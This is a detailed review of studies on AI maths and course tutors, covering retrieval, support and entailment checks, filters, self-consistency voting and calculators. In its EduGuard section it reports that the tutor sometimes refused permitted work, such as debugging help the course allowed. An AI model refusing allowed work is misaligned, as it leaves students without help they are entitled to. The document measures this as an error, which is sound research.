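A much larger set of conversations comes from Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp that serves mainly low-income middle-school students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. In *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning*, Levonian, Henkel and colleagues (2025) analysed 8,755 conversations with 8,168 students and found that the model, GPT-3.5, sent no objectionable messages.

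That result does not measure the accuracy of maths answers. The conversations took place before maths practice began, used no retrieval, and followed a planned sequence about "growth mindset", the idea that ability improves with practice. The researchers tested retrieval separately, on 51 real questions from another maths platform's discussion board, and showed the answers to adults instead of students. The 2025 paper reprints this experiment from *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering* (Levonian, Li and colleagues, 2023), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

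GPT-3.5 answered each question under three prompts: one with no textbook material, a light prompt and a strict prompt. The light prompt included a section of a prealgebra textbook and an instruction to draw on it "only if it is relevant". The strict prompt included the same section and an instruction to reference it. Nine educators and designers of educational technology ranked the answers. They preferred answers from the light prompt to those from the strict prompt in 63.8% of comparisons, and to those written without the textbook in 57.5%. Answers from the strict prompt and those written without the textbook were almost tied.

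The raters also scored groundedness from 0 to 2. Answers averaged 0.52 without the textbook, 0.59 with the light prompt and 0.90 with the strict one. The strict prompt tied answers more closely to the book, but the raters liked those answers less.

One possible reason is that the search often retrieved the wrong section. Only a third of the retrieved sections were even partly relevant to the question, and a model that has to reference an irrelevant section may give an off-topic answer. Levonian and colleagues tested this explanation and found that relevance did not predict which answers people preferred. If anything, the sections were slightly more relevant where people preferred the light prompt's answer to the strict one's. However, the relevance raters agreed so poorly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13) that the test could easily have missed a real link.

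A mismatch between textbook writing and what students ask for may explain it better. A textbook section is written for every reader and covers its topic at length, while a student who types "How do I add line segments again??" probably wants a quick reminder. The prompts also asked for short, simple replies suited to a 13-year-old in Ghana, which are harder to write while using material from an American textbook. The experiment did not test this explanation.

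Raters also modestly preferred answers from the light prompt to answers written without the textbook, which is harder to explain because they saw little difference in groundedness between the two. They were ranking answers by preference, and people can prefer a friendly, clear answer that contains a small mistake. The experiment didn't measure how many errors retrieval prevented.

For a tutoring assistant, the sensible wording probably depends on the question: strict for exam rules, light for explanations of concepts.

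### Questions that the search can't match

Vector search works best when a question names its topic, but many real questions don't. A follow-up such as "Can you explain more?" doesn't resemble anything in the lecture notes, so Beacon and CourseChat rewrite follow-ups before they search. The improvement that Shapiro and Lindemann saw in one course also appeared in the other five, where CourseChat went from identifying the intended topic in 14 to 24 of 60 follow-ups to identifying it in 54 to 60.

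Students also refer to exercises by number. Shen and colleagues found that about 35% of the questions in forum posts from a 400-student data science course concerned a particular project, quiz or exam question. Often the post gave only a label such as "P2 Q10", which has almost no meaning for an embedding model to capture. A keyword search can also fail, because the document may say "Project 2 Question 10".

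Of the 91 posts that Shen and colleagues examined closely, 36 contained a question number. Vector search returned the right question in its top ten results for 27 of those 36. For the other nine, the assistant would have had to help without the text of the exercise.

The solution was to look up these questions directly. A small language model reads the student's post and converts the question's label to a standard form, and a simple program then fetches that question from a question bank. The language model's step was correct 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of post. The main search then uses both the post and the full text of the question.

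Adding documents can make a search worse. When Shen and colleagues included old quizzes and exams, they took up an average of 7.5 of the top ten results for conceptual questions. A quiz question about trees looks very similar to a student's question about trees, but it doesn't explain what a tree is. The researchers removed quizzes and exams from the main search and kept them only in the question bank, which left room in the results for the lecture notes.

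The language of the question also affects which passages the search finds. The assistant was for students who prefer to ask in Mandarin, but the course material was in English. The researchers translated the original English posts into Mandarin and compared the search results. For conceptual posts, searching in Mandarin returned 5.7 of the ten passages that the English version had found. Translating the post back into English before searching raised the overlap to 7.0.

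### Missing and outdated documents

Even a perfect search can only find material that the instructor has uploaded. The 15 students who tried Beacon rated it well overall, but several reported inaccurate or confusing answers, particularly on topics the teaching materials barely covered.

A missing passage matters less when the model already knows the answer. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the search found at least one helpful passage for only 71% of conceptual posts, but graders judged all the answers to conceptual posts correct. GPT-4 presumably knew enough about data science to answer the rest without one. For posts about logistics, the search found a helpful passage more often (81%), but only 81% of the answers were correct. Errors often occurred when a student asked about a specific requirement, such as the format of a plot, that the passages did not mention. GPT-4 then assumed an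 answer instead of saying that the information was missing.

Outdated documents cause a less visible problem. Suppose last year's syllabus is still in the collection and lists problem set 2 as due on Friday 10 October, while this year's lists Friday 9 October. The two sentences are almost identical, so their vectors are too, and the software can't reliably pick the current one by cosine similarity.

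Giving each term's offering its own collection of documents, as CourseChat does, prevents much of this. The instructor decides which documents to include. Separate collections don't help when an instructor extends a deadline in class or by email and leaves the syllabus unchanged. Designers can update an index within minutes without retraining the model, but someone still has to add the new date.

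### Putting the whole course in the prompt

Many of these search problems would disappear if the model received every document with every question. The eleven Münster lectures come to roughly 130,000 words, at about 130 words a minute, and the largest current models can accept that much in a single prompt. The model could then find "P2 Q10" by reading the project handout, or connect a point in lecture 2 with one in lecture 9, without a search having to retrieve both.

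Long prompts aren't practical for every university. CourseChat runs on the business school's own machines, and Shapiro and Lindemann limited each prompt in their model trials to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. Longer prompts also take more computation, and models may overlook part of them. Shapiro and Lindemann cite experiments by Liu and colleagues in which models often made poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. Those were older models, so the problem may be smaller now, but a designer should test for it.

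Wright's 2026 study comes close to testing the idea. It compared ordinary vector search over material from a machine learning course with a wiki that a language model had compiled from the same material. Each wiki page explains a concept, links to related pages and cites the original material. Claude Opus 5 answered 59 questions with each system. GPT-5 mini then graded the answers from 1 to 10 and checked whether every claim came from material that Claude had seen.

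Both systems did well on questions about single facts, with averages of 9.33 for vector search and 9.96 for the wiki. The gap was wider on the 14 questions that required material from several topics, where vector search averaged 8.14 and the wiki 9.93. All the wiki answers to those questions were fully supported, compared with nine (64%) of the vector search answers.

For each question, the search gave Claude only five of the collection's 21 passages, even when the question connected several topics. The whole collection was at most about 31,500 tokens and would have fitted easily into one prompt.

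Wright chose not to test a prompt containing the whole course, because that would mainly have measured how well the model reads. He wanted to know whether the organisation of the material mattered, so he kept the amount of text similar for both systems. The study therefore doesn't show how a whole-course prompt would compare with the wiki, but it does suggest that, in a small course, a search that selects a few passages can leave out material that would have fit in the prompt.

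For a course of this size, the full prompt is the simpler option to try first. A wiki requires a language model to rewrite the course, and any mistake it makes can reach every student who asks about that topic. Staff can at least read the wiki pages in advance, which they can't do with the tutor's answers.

### What the model does with the evidence

A prompt containing the whole course and a good search both give the model the right evidence, but the model can still report it inaccurately. It can leave out a condition, merge two passages that describe different cases, or fill a gap from what it learned in training.

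Wright's results show that even a strong recent model adds claims that its source passages don't contain. With vector search, five of Claude's 14 answers to questions across topics contained such claims, although its instructions were the same as with the wiki. The average score of 8.14 suggests that many of these claims were true, but a student who checked the cited lecture would not find them there.

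Citations do not guarantee a correct answer either. In a check of ten CourseChat answers, every citation led to a real passage, but two of the answers contradicted their sources. Students may not expect such errors, since 13 of the 15 who tried Beacon said that references to source material increased their trust in its answers.

Suppose lecture 6 of a statistics course gives a formula for a confidence interval and says, two lines later, that it holds only for large samples. A student with eight measurements asks how to calculate an interval. The assistant retrieves the right slide, gives the formula and cites the slide, but leaves out the condition. If the student opens the slide to check the answer, they will find the same formula.

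## Can unsupported claims be caught before a student sees them?

Support checks catch many unsupported claims before a student sees them, but they also reject a fair number of supported ones. In a November 2026 test on a standard benchmark, one of the most accurate checkers caught 77% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 18% of supported ones. The answer about the confidence interval would probably pass most checks, because the slide supports everything the answer does include.

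### Comparing a draft with its sources

Suppose a student asks about the sample variance and the assistant drafts this reply: "The sample variance divides by n − 1. This makes it an unbiased estimate of the population variance. In Excel, use VAR.S." Lecture 3 contains only the definition. A claim-by-claim check splits the draft into three claims, finds the passages closest to each claim and tests whether each passage entails it.

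A model labels each pair as entailment, contradiction (the passage rules the claim out) or neutral (neither). Here the lecture entails the first claim, and the other two are neutral, although both are true. An instruction to divide by n would have contradicted the lecture.

The designer then has to decide what to do with neutral claims. A check that rejects only contradictions would let through the Excel tip, but also an invented rule about formula sheets if no document mentions formula sheets. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a faithfulness score that penalizes only contradictions. Answers written without any passages scored 0.978 out of 1, higher than answers written with them (0.893 to 0.902), because there were no passages to contradict. A check that requires entailment would block both the formula sheet rule and the Excel tip.

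Splitting an answer into claims can cause mistakes. "This makes it an unbiased estimate" can't be checked until the software works out what "this" and "it" refer to. The check also needs a rule for combining the results. The prompt in *WinSyn* (2026) gives one point for a supported claim and half a point for a partly supported one, then divides by the number of claims, so an answer with nine supported claims and one false deadline scores 0.9.

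Other checks are narrower:

| Check | What it tests | An error it can catch | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving citations | Whether the cited page exists | A citation to lecture 14 in a 12-lecture course | A citation to a real slide about something else |
| Matching quotations | Whether the quoted words appear in the source | An invented sentence attributed to the textbook | An accurate quotation with a wrong explanation |
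| Testing entailment | Whether the passages imply the claim | "Divide by n" when the lecture has n − 1 | A missing condition, or a mistake in the lecture itself |
| Checking a subject map | Whether the answer fits known relations between concepts | An answer that treats an attack as a defence | A wrong deadline, number or command |

Ordinary software can check almost instantly that a citation points to a real source and that a quotation matches the source's text, without relying on another model's judgement. Checking whether the source supports the claim (entailment) requires a model, which can also make mistakes.

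### CyberBOT's map of the subject

*CyberBOT* (Zhao, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for a graduate cloud computing course at Arizona State University. Its final check compares the answer with an ontology, a map of the kinds of things in a subject and how they can relate. An earlier paper on this approach, *Ontology-Aware RAG for Improved Question-Answering in Cybersecurity Education* (2024), took its map from an existing database of cybersecurity concepts. That map has 12 types of entity, such as attacks, tools and vulnerabilities, and nine relations between them. One rule is that an attacker can exploit a vulnerability.

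CyberBOT uses the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write the answer and to check it. When checking, the model receives the question, the answer and the map, but not the course passages. It returns a pass or fail, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a short reason, and CyberBOT rejects answers that score below a threshold. The prompt includes scored examples. A correct definition of a vulnerability passes with 0.95, while "Techniques are used to protect systems" fails with 0.4 because it is too vague. "Paris is the capital of France" is true but scores 0 because it has nothing to do with the subject.

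A map of general relations can't help check details such as port numbers or project deadlines. This is a gap in CyberBOT because its drafting prompt lets the model answer from its own knowledge when the passages lack the facts, and the map is then the only check on the answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested the whole system on about 3,500 cybersecurity questions, and its answers averaged 0.788 out of 1 for faithfulness to the retrieved text. They did not test the map check separately, so its catch rate is unknown. The questions were built from the same database as the original map, so answers to them probably fit the map better than answers to students' own questions would.

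### How Jill Watson checks an answer

Jill Watson tests answers against the passages themselves. Taneja and colleagues set out the procedure in detail:

1. *Prepare the documents.* The software cuts them into overlapping passages of at least 500 characters. ChatGPT tidies each passage, gives it a heading and writes a summary. The summary helps when, for example, the original mentions an exam on one line and its date on another.
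2. *Rank the passages.* The software compares the question with both the tidied text and the summary of each passage, and uses the higher score. It keeps the top 20.
3. *Write a draft.* ChatGPT tries to answer from the first five passages.
4. *Look for a refusal.* ChatGPT then classifies its own draft. If the draft says the information is missing or refers the student to staff, the assistant goes back to step 3 with the next five passages.
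5. *Test for entailment.* If the draft does answer the question, ChatGPT judges whether those five passages imply it. If they do, the student sees the answer as it is. If they don't, the assistant adds a warning that its confidence is low and encourages the student to check.

If all four batches end in refusals, the assistant returns the last one, marked as low confidence.

The search stops at the first draft that answers the question, even if that draft then fails the entailment test. Suppose the passage explaining the abbreviation RPM is ranked eighth. If ChatGPT guesses a meaning from the first five passages, the student gets the guess with a warning, and the assistant never reaches the eighth passage. Moving on to the next batch of passages after a failed test might fix this, but the student would wait longer.

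The student in the real RPM exchange didn't get a warning either, because the first version Georgia Tech deployed had no entailment warnings or citations.

Taneja and colleagues tested the full system on 150 questions about an AI course. Four students wrote the questions from the syllabus, e-book and video transcripts, and deliberately included some that the documents couldn't answer. Human graders passed 76.7% of Jill Watson's answers and 31.3% of those from OpenAI Assistants, a general service that also answers from uploaded documents and used the same GPT-3.5 model.

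The paper gives each type of failure as a percentage of the failures, which makes the results easy to misread. These are the approximate numbers of answers:

| | Jill Watson | OpenAI Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 115 | 47 |
| Failed | 35 | 103 |
| Failures that graders called harmful | 2 | 17 |
| Failures that probably involved poor retrieval | 20 | 70 |

"Harmful" here means misleading in a way that could hurt the student. The published figures of 5.7% and 16.5% are shares of the 35 and 103 failures, which equal 1.3% and 11.3% of all 150 answers. A news page from Georgia Tech gives slightly different pass rates, 78.7% and 30.7%, and reports that Jill Watson's accuracy on such tests ranged from 75% to 97% depending on the source of the content.

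The gap between the two systems is large, but the test can't show how much of it comes from the entailment check, because Jill Watson also differs in how it prepares documents, searches them and words its prompts. Taneja and colleagues don't report how many of the 35 failures carried a warning. They chose the wording of the entailment prompt that caught the most unsupported answers, but they don't report what share it caught.

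### What the CourseChat tests found

The CourseChat tests covered each stage separately but used small sets of questions that the researchers had selected. Shapiro and Lindemann replayed 20 scripted conversations in each of the six courses. As described earlier, the system identified the intended topic much more often after a change to how it interprets follow-ups.

Even after that change, the search found no suitable passage in 93 of the 400 turns across five of the courses. Twelve of these were intentional, because the question fell outside a module that the instructor had locked. Another 15 were follow-ups to quiz questions, and the remaining 66 covered 24 topics. When Shapiro and Lindemann searched for those topics using clearly worded questions, they found evidence for 19. Most of the misses therefore came from how the question was worded, not from gaps in the course material. A support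 check can't fix this, because it only runs once there is a draft.

Shapiro and Lindemann also report an audit of ten requests about textbook material:

- Three replies were supported.
- In four cases, the search missed evidence that was in the collection.
- Two replies contradicted their sources.
- One reply was only partly grounded.

The requests were chosen to diagnose problems, so two in ten is not an estimate of how often students would see such errors.

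The trial version of CourseChat had stricter checks. Its larger model had to list its sources with exact quotations before answering, and software confirmed that the quotations and source numbers were genuine. Across the 12 cases, nine answers passed and three were withheld, one of them needlessly. One of the nine was materially wrong, but quotation matching couldn't catch the error because the quoted text was real and the mistake was in the explanation.

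A reviewer compared these 12 results with those from the version already in use. Five were better, three were about the same, one was mixed and three were worse. The trial changed the model, the prompt and the checks at once, so the results can't be credited to the checks alone. Shapiro and Lindemann decided not to deploy the trial version.

They also tried an entailment classifier to flag answers whose contradiction score passed a threshold. It missed both real errors they gave it, although it caught simplified versions of some errors. One likely reason is that a blunt false sentence is easier to compare with a source than the same mistake inside a longer explanation. Two errors are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but these misses are a good reason to test a checker on an assistant's real mistakes rather than invented ones.

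### How accurate are support checkers?

Much larger tests exist outside education. LLM-AggreFact is a benchmark of claims from 11 datasets, including news summaries, meeting summaries and answers to questions. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by an accompanying document. Checkers are usually scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they keep and the share of unsupported claims they catch. Random guessing would score 50%.

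*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tests a system that asks two commercial models questions about each part of a claim. It also asks a third model unless the first two confidently agree that the claim is supported, and it counts a contradiction only if two models find it. The system's balanced accuracy on all 29,320 test claims was 79.5%, matching the best published result. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the system, but they fixed its design before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

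The system kept 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its models, used alone, kept more of the supported claims (89.1%) but caught fewer of the unsupported ones (66.6%).

The results behind those averages vary widely by type of text. One dataset pairs long news articles with summaries of several sentences, which are mostly right but sometimes contain a wrong detail. The full system caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries in that dataset, and the lenient model caught 21. A tutoring answer that is right except for one condition poses a similar problem. On a dataset of answers to experts' questions, all the leading systems scored around 60%, not much better than guessing.

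Two checkers can also have nearly the same overall score but make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and a probability. On 495 claims from the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Jev 73.3%. But GPT-6 Astra let through 14.1% of unsupported claims, compared with 23.2% for Jev. The published counts imply that GPT-6 Astra also rejected more of the supported claims, about 27% compared with about 18% for Jev.

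GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims, and Jev cost about five cents. Reasoning for longer barely changed GPT-6 Astra's accuracy. Using both models wouldn't solve the problem either, since they were both wrong on 66 claims, about three times as many as would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

Checkers are more reliable when they are confident. In the test by Hobbs and Hinson, the first two models confidently agreed that a claim was supported in about 20% of cases, and 98.7% of those verdicts were correct. A tutoring assistant could show such answers immediately and run slower checks only on the rest, though that would still be most of the answers.

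Smaller studies have compared LLM judges with people. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers for faithfulness. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other (1 would be perfect), but each expert's scores correlated with the LLM judge's at just above 0.77. In *InsightRAG* (2026), people rechecked 24 of an automatic judge's verdicts on citations and agreed with 20. The judge was more lenient in the other four. The sample is tiny, but leniency is the more dangerous error here because it lets unsupported claims reach students.

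### What a filter does to 100 answers

Suppose an assistant drafts 100 answers and 10 are wrong. A filter stops seven of the wrong answers, but also nine of the 90 correct ones. Students see the other 84 answers, three of which are wrong, so the error rate they see falls from 10% to 3.6%.

In exchange, 16 questions go unanswered, including nine for which the draft answer was correct. The filter is invented, but it catches 70% of wrong answers and keeps 90% of correct ones, much like the lenient model in the GauntletScore test.

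The same calculation works for other rates. If w is the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts that the filter catches and f the share of correct drafts that it stops, then:

share of shown answers that are wrong = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.84, or 3.6%. In the next table, the filter stays the same and only the assistant's error rate changes. The table uses 1,000 drafts to avoid fractions.

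| Drafts that are wrong | Wrong answers stopped | Correct answers stopped | Answers shown | Wrong among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 888 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 840 | 3.6% |
| 30% | 210 | 70 | 720 | 12.5% |

The filter blocks three wrong answers for every correct one when the assistant is unreliable, but seven correct answers for every wrong one when the assistant is very good. Experts judged about 2% of SAM's answers about the neural networks lecture incorrect, so this filter would mostly remove good explanations there. That might still be worthwhile for questions about exam rules, where a wrong answer is harmful and the student can ask the instructor instead.

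A real detector shows the same effect. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 34.9% of the test answers contained a hallucination. The detector was right about 80.8% of the answers it flagged, but it missed 203 hallucinated answers. If it kept the same catch and false alarm rates on a course where only 5% of answers were hallucinated, 29% of its flags would be correct.

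Checks may still be needed even as models improve. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the latest models from four leading companies hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2% when summarizing documents. Rates for answers to students' questions may be quite different, so a university would need to check a sample of its own assistant's answers before choosing a filter.

The calculation also treats the filter as if it tested for truth, whereas a support check tests only for backing.

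Showing an answer with a warning, instead of withholding it, makes false alarms less harmful. If the assistant showed all 100 answers and put a warning on the 16 that failed, nine students would see a correct answer with an unnecessary warning instead of no answer. The other seven would see a wrong answer with a warning, which helps only if they take the warning seriously.

Another option is to send flagged answers to staff. *TeachMateGPT* (2026) does this for assessment questions drafted by a model. It lists the least-supported questions first, and the teacher accepts, edits or discards them. This suits quizzes prepared in advance better than questions students ask when no teacher is available.

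### How strict should a check be?

Most of the accuracy figures above are for single claims, but students read whole answers. If a checker wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it has a 57% chance of rejecting at least one claim in an answer with eight claims, all supported. An assistant that withheld every answer with a rejected claim would withhold more than half of these good answers.

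Designers therefore usually allow some failures. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming tutor that finds three passages for each claim. A small classifier, separate from the model that writes the answers, estimates the probability that each passage entails the claim. A claim counts as supported if at least one passage reaches 0.65. If more than 20% of an answer's claims fail, the tutor rewrites the answer once. If the new version also fails, the tutor declines to answer and offers guidance instead. So an answer with eight claims can pass with one unsupported claim, even if that claim is the deadline the student asked about.

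Hossain and colleagues also ran the tutor with the check removed, which neither the Jill Watson nor the CyberBOT study did. On 600 questions written by instructors and teaching assistants, 10.0% of the claims in the answers were unsupported without the check, compared with 4.9% with it. Adding the check also raised the share of correct answers from 86.8% to 90.1%.

When the model that wrote the answers also checked them, 7.7% of claims were unsupported. A model may repeat its own mistakes when it checks its work, and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists LLM judges' preference for their own output as a known risk.

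These results are encouraging, but Hossain and colleagues don't make clear whether people or software counted the unsupported claims. If the classifier that filtered the answers also counted the claims, part of the improvement would be automatic, because the classifier would be checking answers it had already filtered.

They then varied the share of unsupported claims that an answer could contain before the tutor rewrote it:

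| Unsupported claims allowed | Unsupported claims in final answers | Good answers needlessly refused or rewritten | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 20% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

Tightening the limit from 20% to 10% removed about one unsupported claim in every hundred and nearly doubled the number of good answers that the tutor refused or rewrote. The differences in correctness are small enough to be due to chance.

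Hossain and colleagues also examined 110 of the tutor's remaining errors. Incomplete retrieval was the most common cause (31%). Another 24% involved how code behaves, such as in unusual cases. Running a program often shows whether a loop will stop, but a classifier that compares texts can't reliably predict this. In 15%, the tutor refused too readily, for example when a student asked for debugging help that the course allowed.

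### Examples and analogies with no source

A strict filter is a particular problem for teaching because good explanations often include things that aren't in any document. A tutor might explain why the sample variance divides by n − 1 by comparing it to people taking the last seats in a cinema, where everyone has a choice except the last person. The deviations from the mean must add up to zero, so once all but one are known, the last is fixed. This analogy is useful even if no statistics lecture mentions cinemas, but a check that requires the source documents to entail every statement would reject it.

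Shapiro and Lindemann's entailment classifier labelled a hypothetical teaching example neutral. They concluded that rejecting everything not labelled as entailed would suppress legitimate teaching. In their view, a tutor needs to distinguish concepts that the course supports from example values it has made up, facts it doesn't have and guarantees it can't justify.

Some checkers accept certain claims without a source. The prompt in *WinSyn* counts common knowledge as supported. *SCRIBE* (2025), which answers students' questions about their feedback reports, allows general study advice without a source but rejects invented definitions and any guarantee about what will be in the exam. These exceptions preserve useful explanations, but the checking model has to judge which unsourced claims are harmless, and it may let a misleading analogy through.

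It is clearer to have the assistant label its examples as invented and to check only its statements about the course or the subject for support. The check would then require a source for "the sample variance divides by n − 1" but not for "Suppose three students score 2, 4 and 6."

The assistant still has to get the example right. The mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, the squared deviations add up to 8, and dividing by n − 1 = 2 gives a sample variance of 4. If the assistant mistakenly divided by 3, it would get about 2.67. Neither result appears in the lecture, so an entailment classifier might well label both answers neutral. To tell them apart, the assistant has to redo the calculation or compare several attempts at it.

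## Can repeated solutions and exact calculation catch mistakes?

If a model usually solves a problem correctly, having it solve the problem several times and keeping the most common answer will remove many of its slips. A calculator removes arithmetic errors. An entailment check usually misses both kinds of error. Repeated solutions and calculators don't help much with finding where a student went wrong, and models make mistakes at this even on problems they can solve.

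### Solving the problem several times

Researchers call the voting method self-consistency. The software sends the model the same problem several times, with some randomness so that the solutions differ. It then groups the solutions by final answer, treating 1/2 and 0.5 as the same, and shows the student a solution from the largest group. If six of nine attempts to find the sample variance of 2, 4 and 6 end in 4, two in 2.67 and one in 8, the student sees one of the six.

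Suppose each solution has the same probability p of being correct, independently of the others. For an odd number of solutions n, the probability that more than half are correct is:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of correct solutions, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n are correct. With nine solutions, the majority is correct when at least five are correct. This happens about 90% of the time if p is 70%, but only about 27% of the time if p is 40%, in which case voting is less accurate than using a single solution.

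But self-consistency picks the most common answer, so the correct one doesn't need a majority. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and its wrong attempts are spread evenly over six different answers. The correct answer then wins about 74% of votes among nine attempts, with ties broken at random. Careless slips tend to scatter like this, because one attempt drops a minus sign and another miscopies a number.

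Taking more attempts, however, makes a wrong answer more likely to win the vote when the error comes from a misconception. If the model has learned to divide by n when it calculates a sample variance, most of its attempts will give 2.67. The attempts aren't independent because they share the same error.

Voting did little to correct grading mistakes in *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?* (Bhandari and Pardos, 2025). The study gave three OpenAI models the correct answers to 20 algebra questions and used them to grade 18,000 worked solutions written by other language models. Taking a vote across ten gradings by each model raised agreement with human graders by between 0.05 and 1.3 percentage points, to between 91.9% and 94.5%. On one question, the human graders accepted 17% of the solutions, while GPT-4o accepted 44% before the vote and 45% after it. Its agreement with the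 human graders on that question stayed at 67%.

### An early test in algebra and statistics

Pardos and Bhandari (2024) ran the best-known test of self-consistency in tutoring in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, using a 2022 version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. They had it write a worked solution to each problem as a hint, and six undergraduates checked the working and the answer. On average, 32% of problems had a hint that failed this check. The researchers then generated ten solutions per problem and checked the most common answer.

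| Subject | Errors with one solution | Errors with the most common of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Each subject had only 11 to 24 problems, so the 2% figures, which are averages over the six checkers, amount to less than one problem. Voting probably helped less in statistics because the problems were about independent and mutually exclusive events, which people often confuse. A model that confuses them may repeat the same wrong method in most of its attempts.

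The second part of the study measured learning. The researchers recruited adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and 274 of them finished the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the four subjects and one of three conditions: no hints, hints written by human tutors, or ChatGPT's worked solutions. Participants took a three-question test, practised on five problems and then took the same test again. Even those without hints could check whether they were right and reveal the final answer.

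| Help during practice | Participants | First test | Second test | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 90 | 55.15% | 57.01% | 1.85 |
| Human tutors' hints | 86 | 53.46% | 65.09% | 11.62 |
| ChatGPT's hints | 98 | 43.51% | 60.52% | 17.00 |

The gain was significantly larger with ChatGPT's hints than with no hints. The difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.416). The ChatGPT group also started with the lowest scores, so it had more room to improve, and it finished below the group with human hints.

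Bhandari checked every ChatGPT hint before the experiment and removed any problem whose hint was wrong, so learners never saw the faulty hints. The learning results therefore show only that correct hints from ChatGPT can help. Finding out whether learners can cope with a 32% error rate would take an experiment with deliberately wrong feedback. The study also didn't test a tutor that relies on voting alone, because each hint was a single solution that a person had approved rather than one chosen by vote.

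Checking a hint took about 38 seconds on average. A publisher could easily spend that long on each hint for a fixed set of exercises, but no one can check hints in advance for problems that students type in themselves.

### Letting software do the arithmetic

With a calculator, the model writes an expression, a separate program evaluates it, and the model uses the result in its reply. With code execution, which handles longer calculations, the model writes a short program, and the system runs it and returns the output.

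With these tools, the model still chooses which calculation to run. In the programming language Python, `statistics.variance([2, 4, 6])` returns 4, while `statistics.pvariance([2, 4, 6])` returns about 2.67 because it divides by n. Both calculations are exact, but only the first gives the sample variance as the course defines it. A calculator also can't detect when the model has copied one of the student's numbers incorrectly.

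Khanmigo, the tutor made by the non-profit Khan Academy, is one of the best-documented examples of exact calculation. DiCerbo's *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* reports that Khan Academy built a calculator for numerical problems instead of relying on the language model's predictions. AI for Education's *Real Talk About GenAI Applications in Education* describes the calculator as based on Python, with results that go back into the conversation without the student seeing them. Students may notice only a message that Khanmigo is "doing math", which appears while the calculator runs, according to Khan Academy's *Why We're Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring*.

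Khanmigo now has a "math agent", a separate component that checks calculations and expressions before Khanmigo replies. From October 2025 to April 2026, Khan Academy tested ways to make this agent faster. Shorter messages from the agent to Khanmigo cut the average response time by three seconds. Skipping the agent when a message needed no mathematical check saved another 0.3 seconds.

Having the agent check only the student's existing work, instead of also solving the rest of the problem, saved 0.4 seconds and halved how often Khanmigo gave the answer away. A tutor that has just received a full solution is probably more likely to reveal it.

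Khan Academy reports that mathematical accuracy held steady in these tests, but it doesn't give the error rate. Every version of the tutor tested already had the agent, so the tests show how to make the check cheaper but not how many mistakes it prevents.

### Answer keys and the student's working

If an exercise comes from a fixed collection, the tutor can look up the solution instead of working it out. In a manual review of conversations, DiCerbo's colleagues found that Khanmigo was more accurate when it had the human-written steps, hints and solutions for the exercise. They changed the system to always fetch these first. LearnLM had the same advantage in the UK classroom trial.

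Answer keys can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes experts' audits of cases in which leading models appeared to fail physics problems. Flaws in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the cases. If most of a model's repeated solutions disagree with the key, it makes sense to have the instructor check the problem before the tutor tells students they are wrong.

An answer key contains the right answer, but the tutor still has to check the student's working. Software can do some of this exactly. For example, if a student expands (x + 3)² as x² + 9, substituting x = 1 gives 16 for the first expression and 10 for the second, so the step is wrong. Substituting x = 0 gives 9 for both and misses the error, so a program should try several values or use algebra software to compare the expressions. Neither method shows whether the student misremembered a rule or forgot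 to write the middle term.

Students can also reach a correct answer by a route the key doesn't show. Khan Academy instructs its model to write out, before replying, all the ways the student may have arrived at their answer. DiCerbo reports that this significantly improved the conversations, but gives no figures.

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, measured how much this information helps. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on four versions of tutoring conversations: the conversation alone, or the conversation with the correct solution, a note stating whether the student's solution was correct, or both. GPT-5 judged whether the replies were factually correct, including whether they misstated what the student had written.

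| Information given to the tutor | Factually correct replies | When the student was wrong | When the student was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 46.3% | 21.5% | 69.1% |
| Conversation and correct solution | 49.7% | 26.5% | 71.0% |
| Conversation and note on correctness | 55.6% | 35.9% | 73.7% |
| All three | 59.7% | 39.7% | 78.1% |

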